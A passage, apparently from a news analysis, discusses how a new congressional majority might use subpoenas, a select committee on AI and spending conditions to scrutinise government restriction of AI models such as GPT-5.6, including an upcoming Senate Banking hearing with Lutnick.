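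Investigations need fewer votes, since a Democratic majority on a committee is enough to issue a subpoena. Warner would normally be in line to chair the Intelligence Committee. As chairman, he could put some of the August questions to officials and hear in private evidence they would not give in public.

His committee could not easily cover the whole subject, because the Banking Committee handles export controls and the Commerce Committee oversees the department's AI testers. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, suggested a select committee on AI with its own powers and resources, and Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan one for the House. A select committee could follow a single case, such as GPT-5.6, from the White House to the Commerce Department and the company. The Senate would have to give it authority to demand documents, or it could become one more body sending questions.

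Officials can still resist a subpoena, and a court fight could take years. The new majority may get results faster by using its control over spending. Kessler's agency asked in 2026 to more than double its enforcement budget, and Congress could make part of any increase conditional on a report about the agency's "is informed" letters. That condition would have to be in a spending bill that Trump signs, but he would have a reason to sign it.

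Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee even earlier, on December 17. The hearing follows a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, so senators may spend little time on Anthropic. But Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, could ask him whether he still believes he can restrict a model by private letter.
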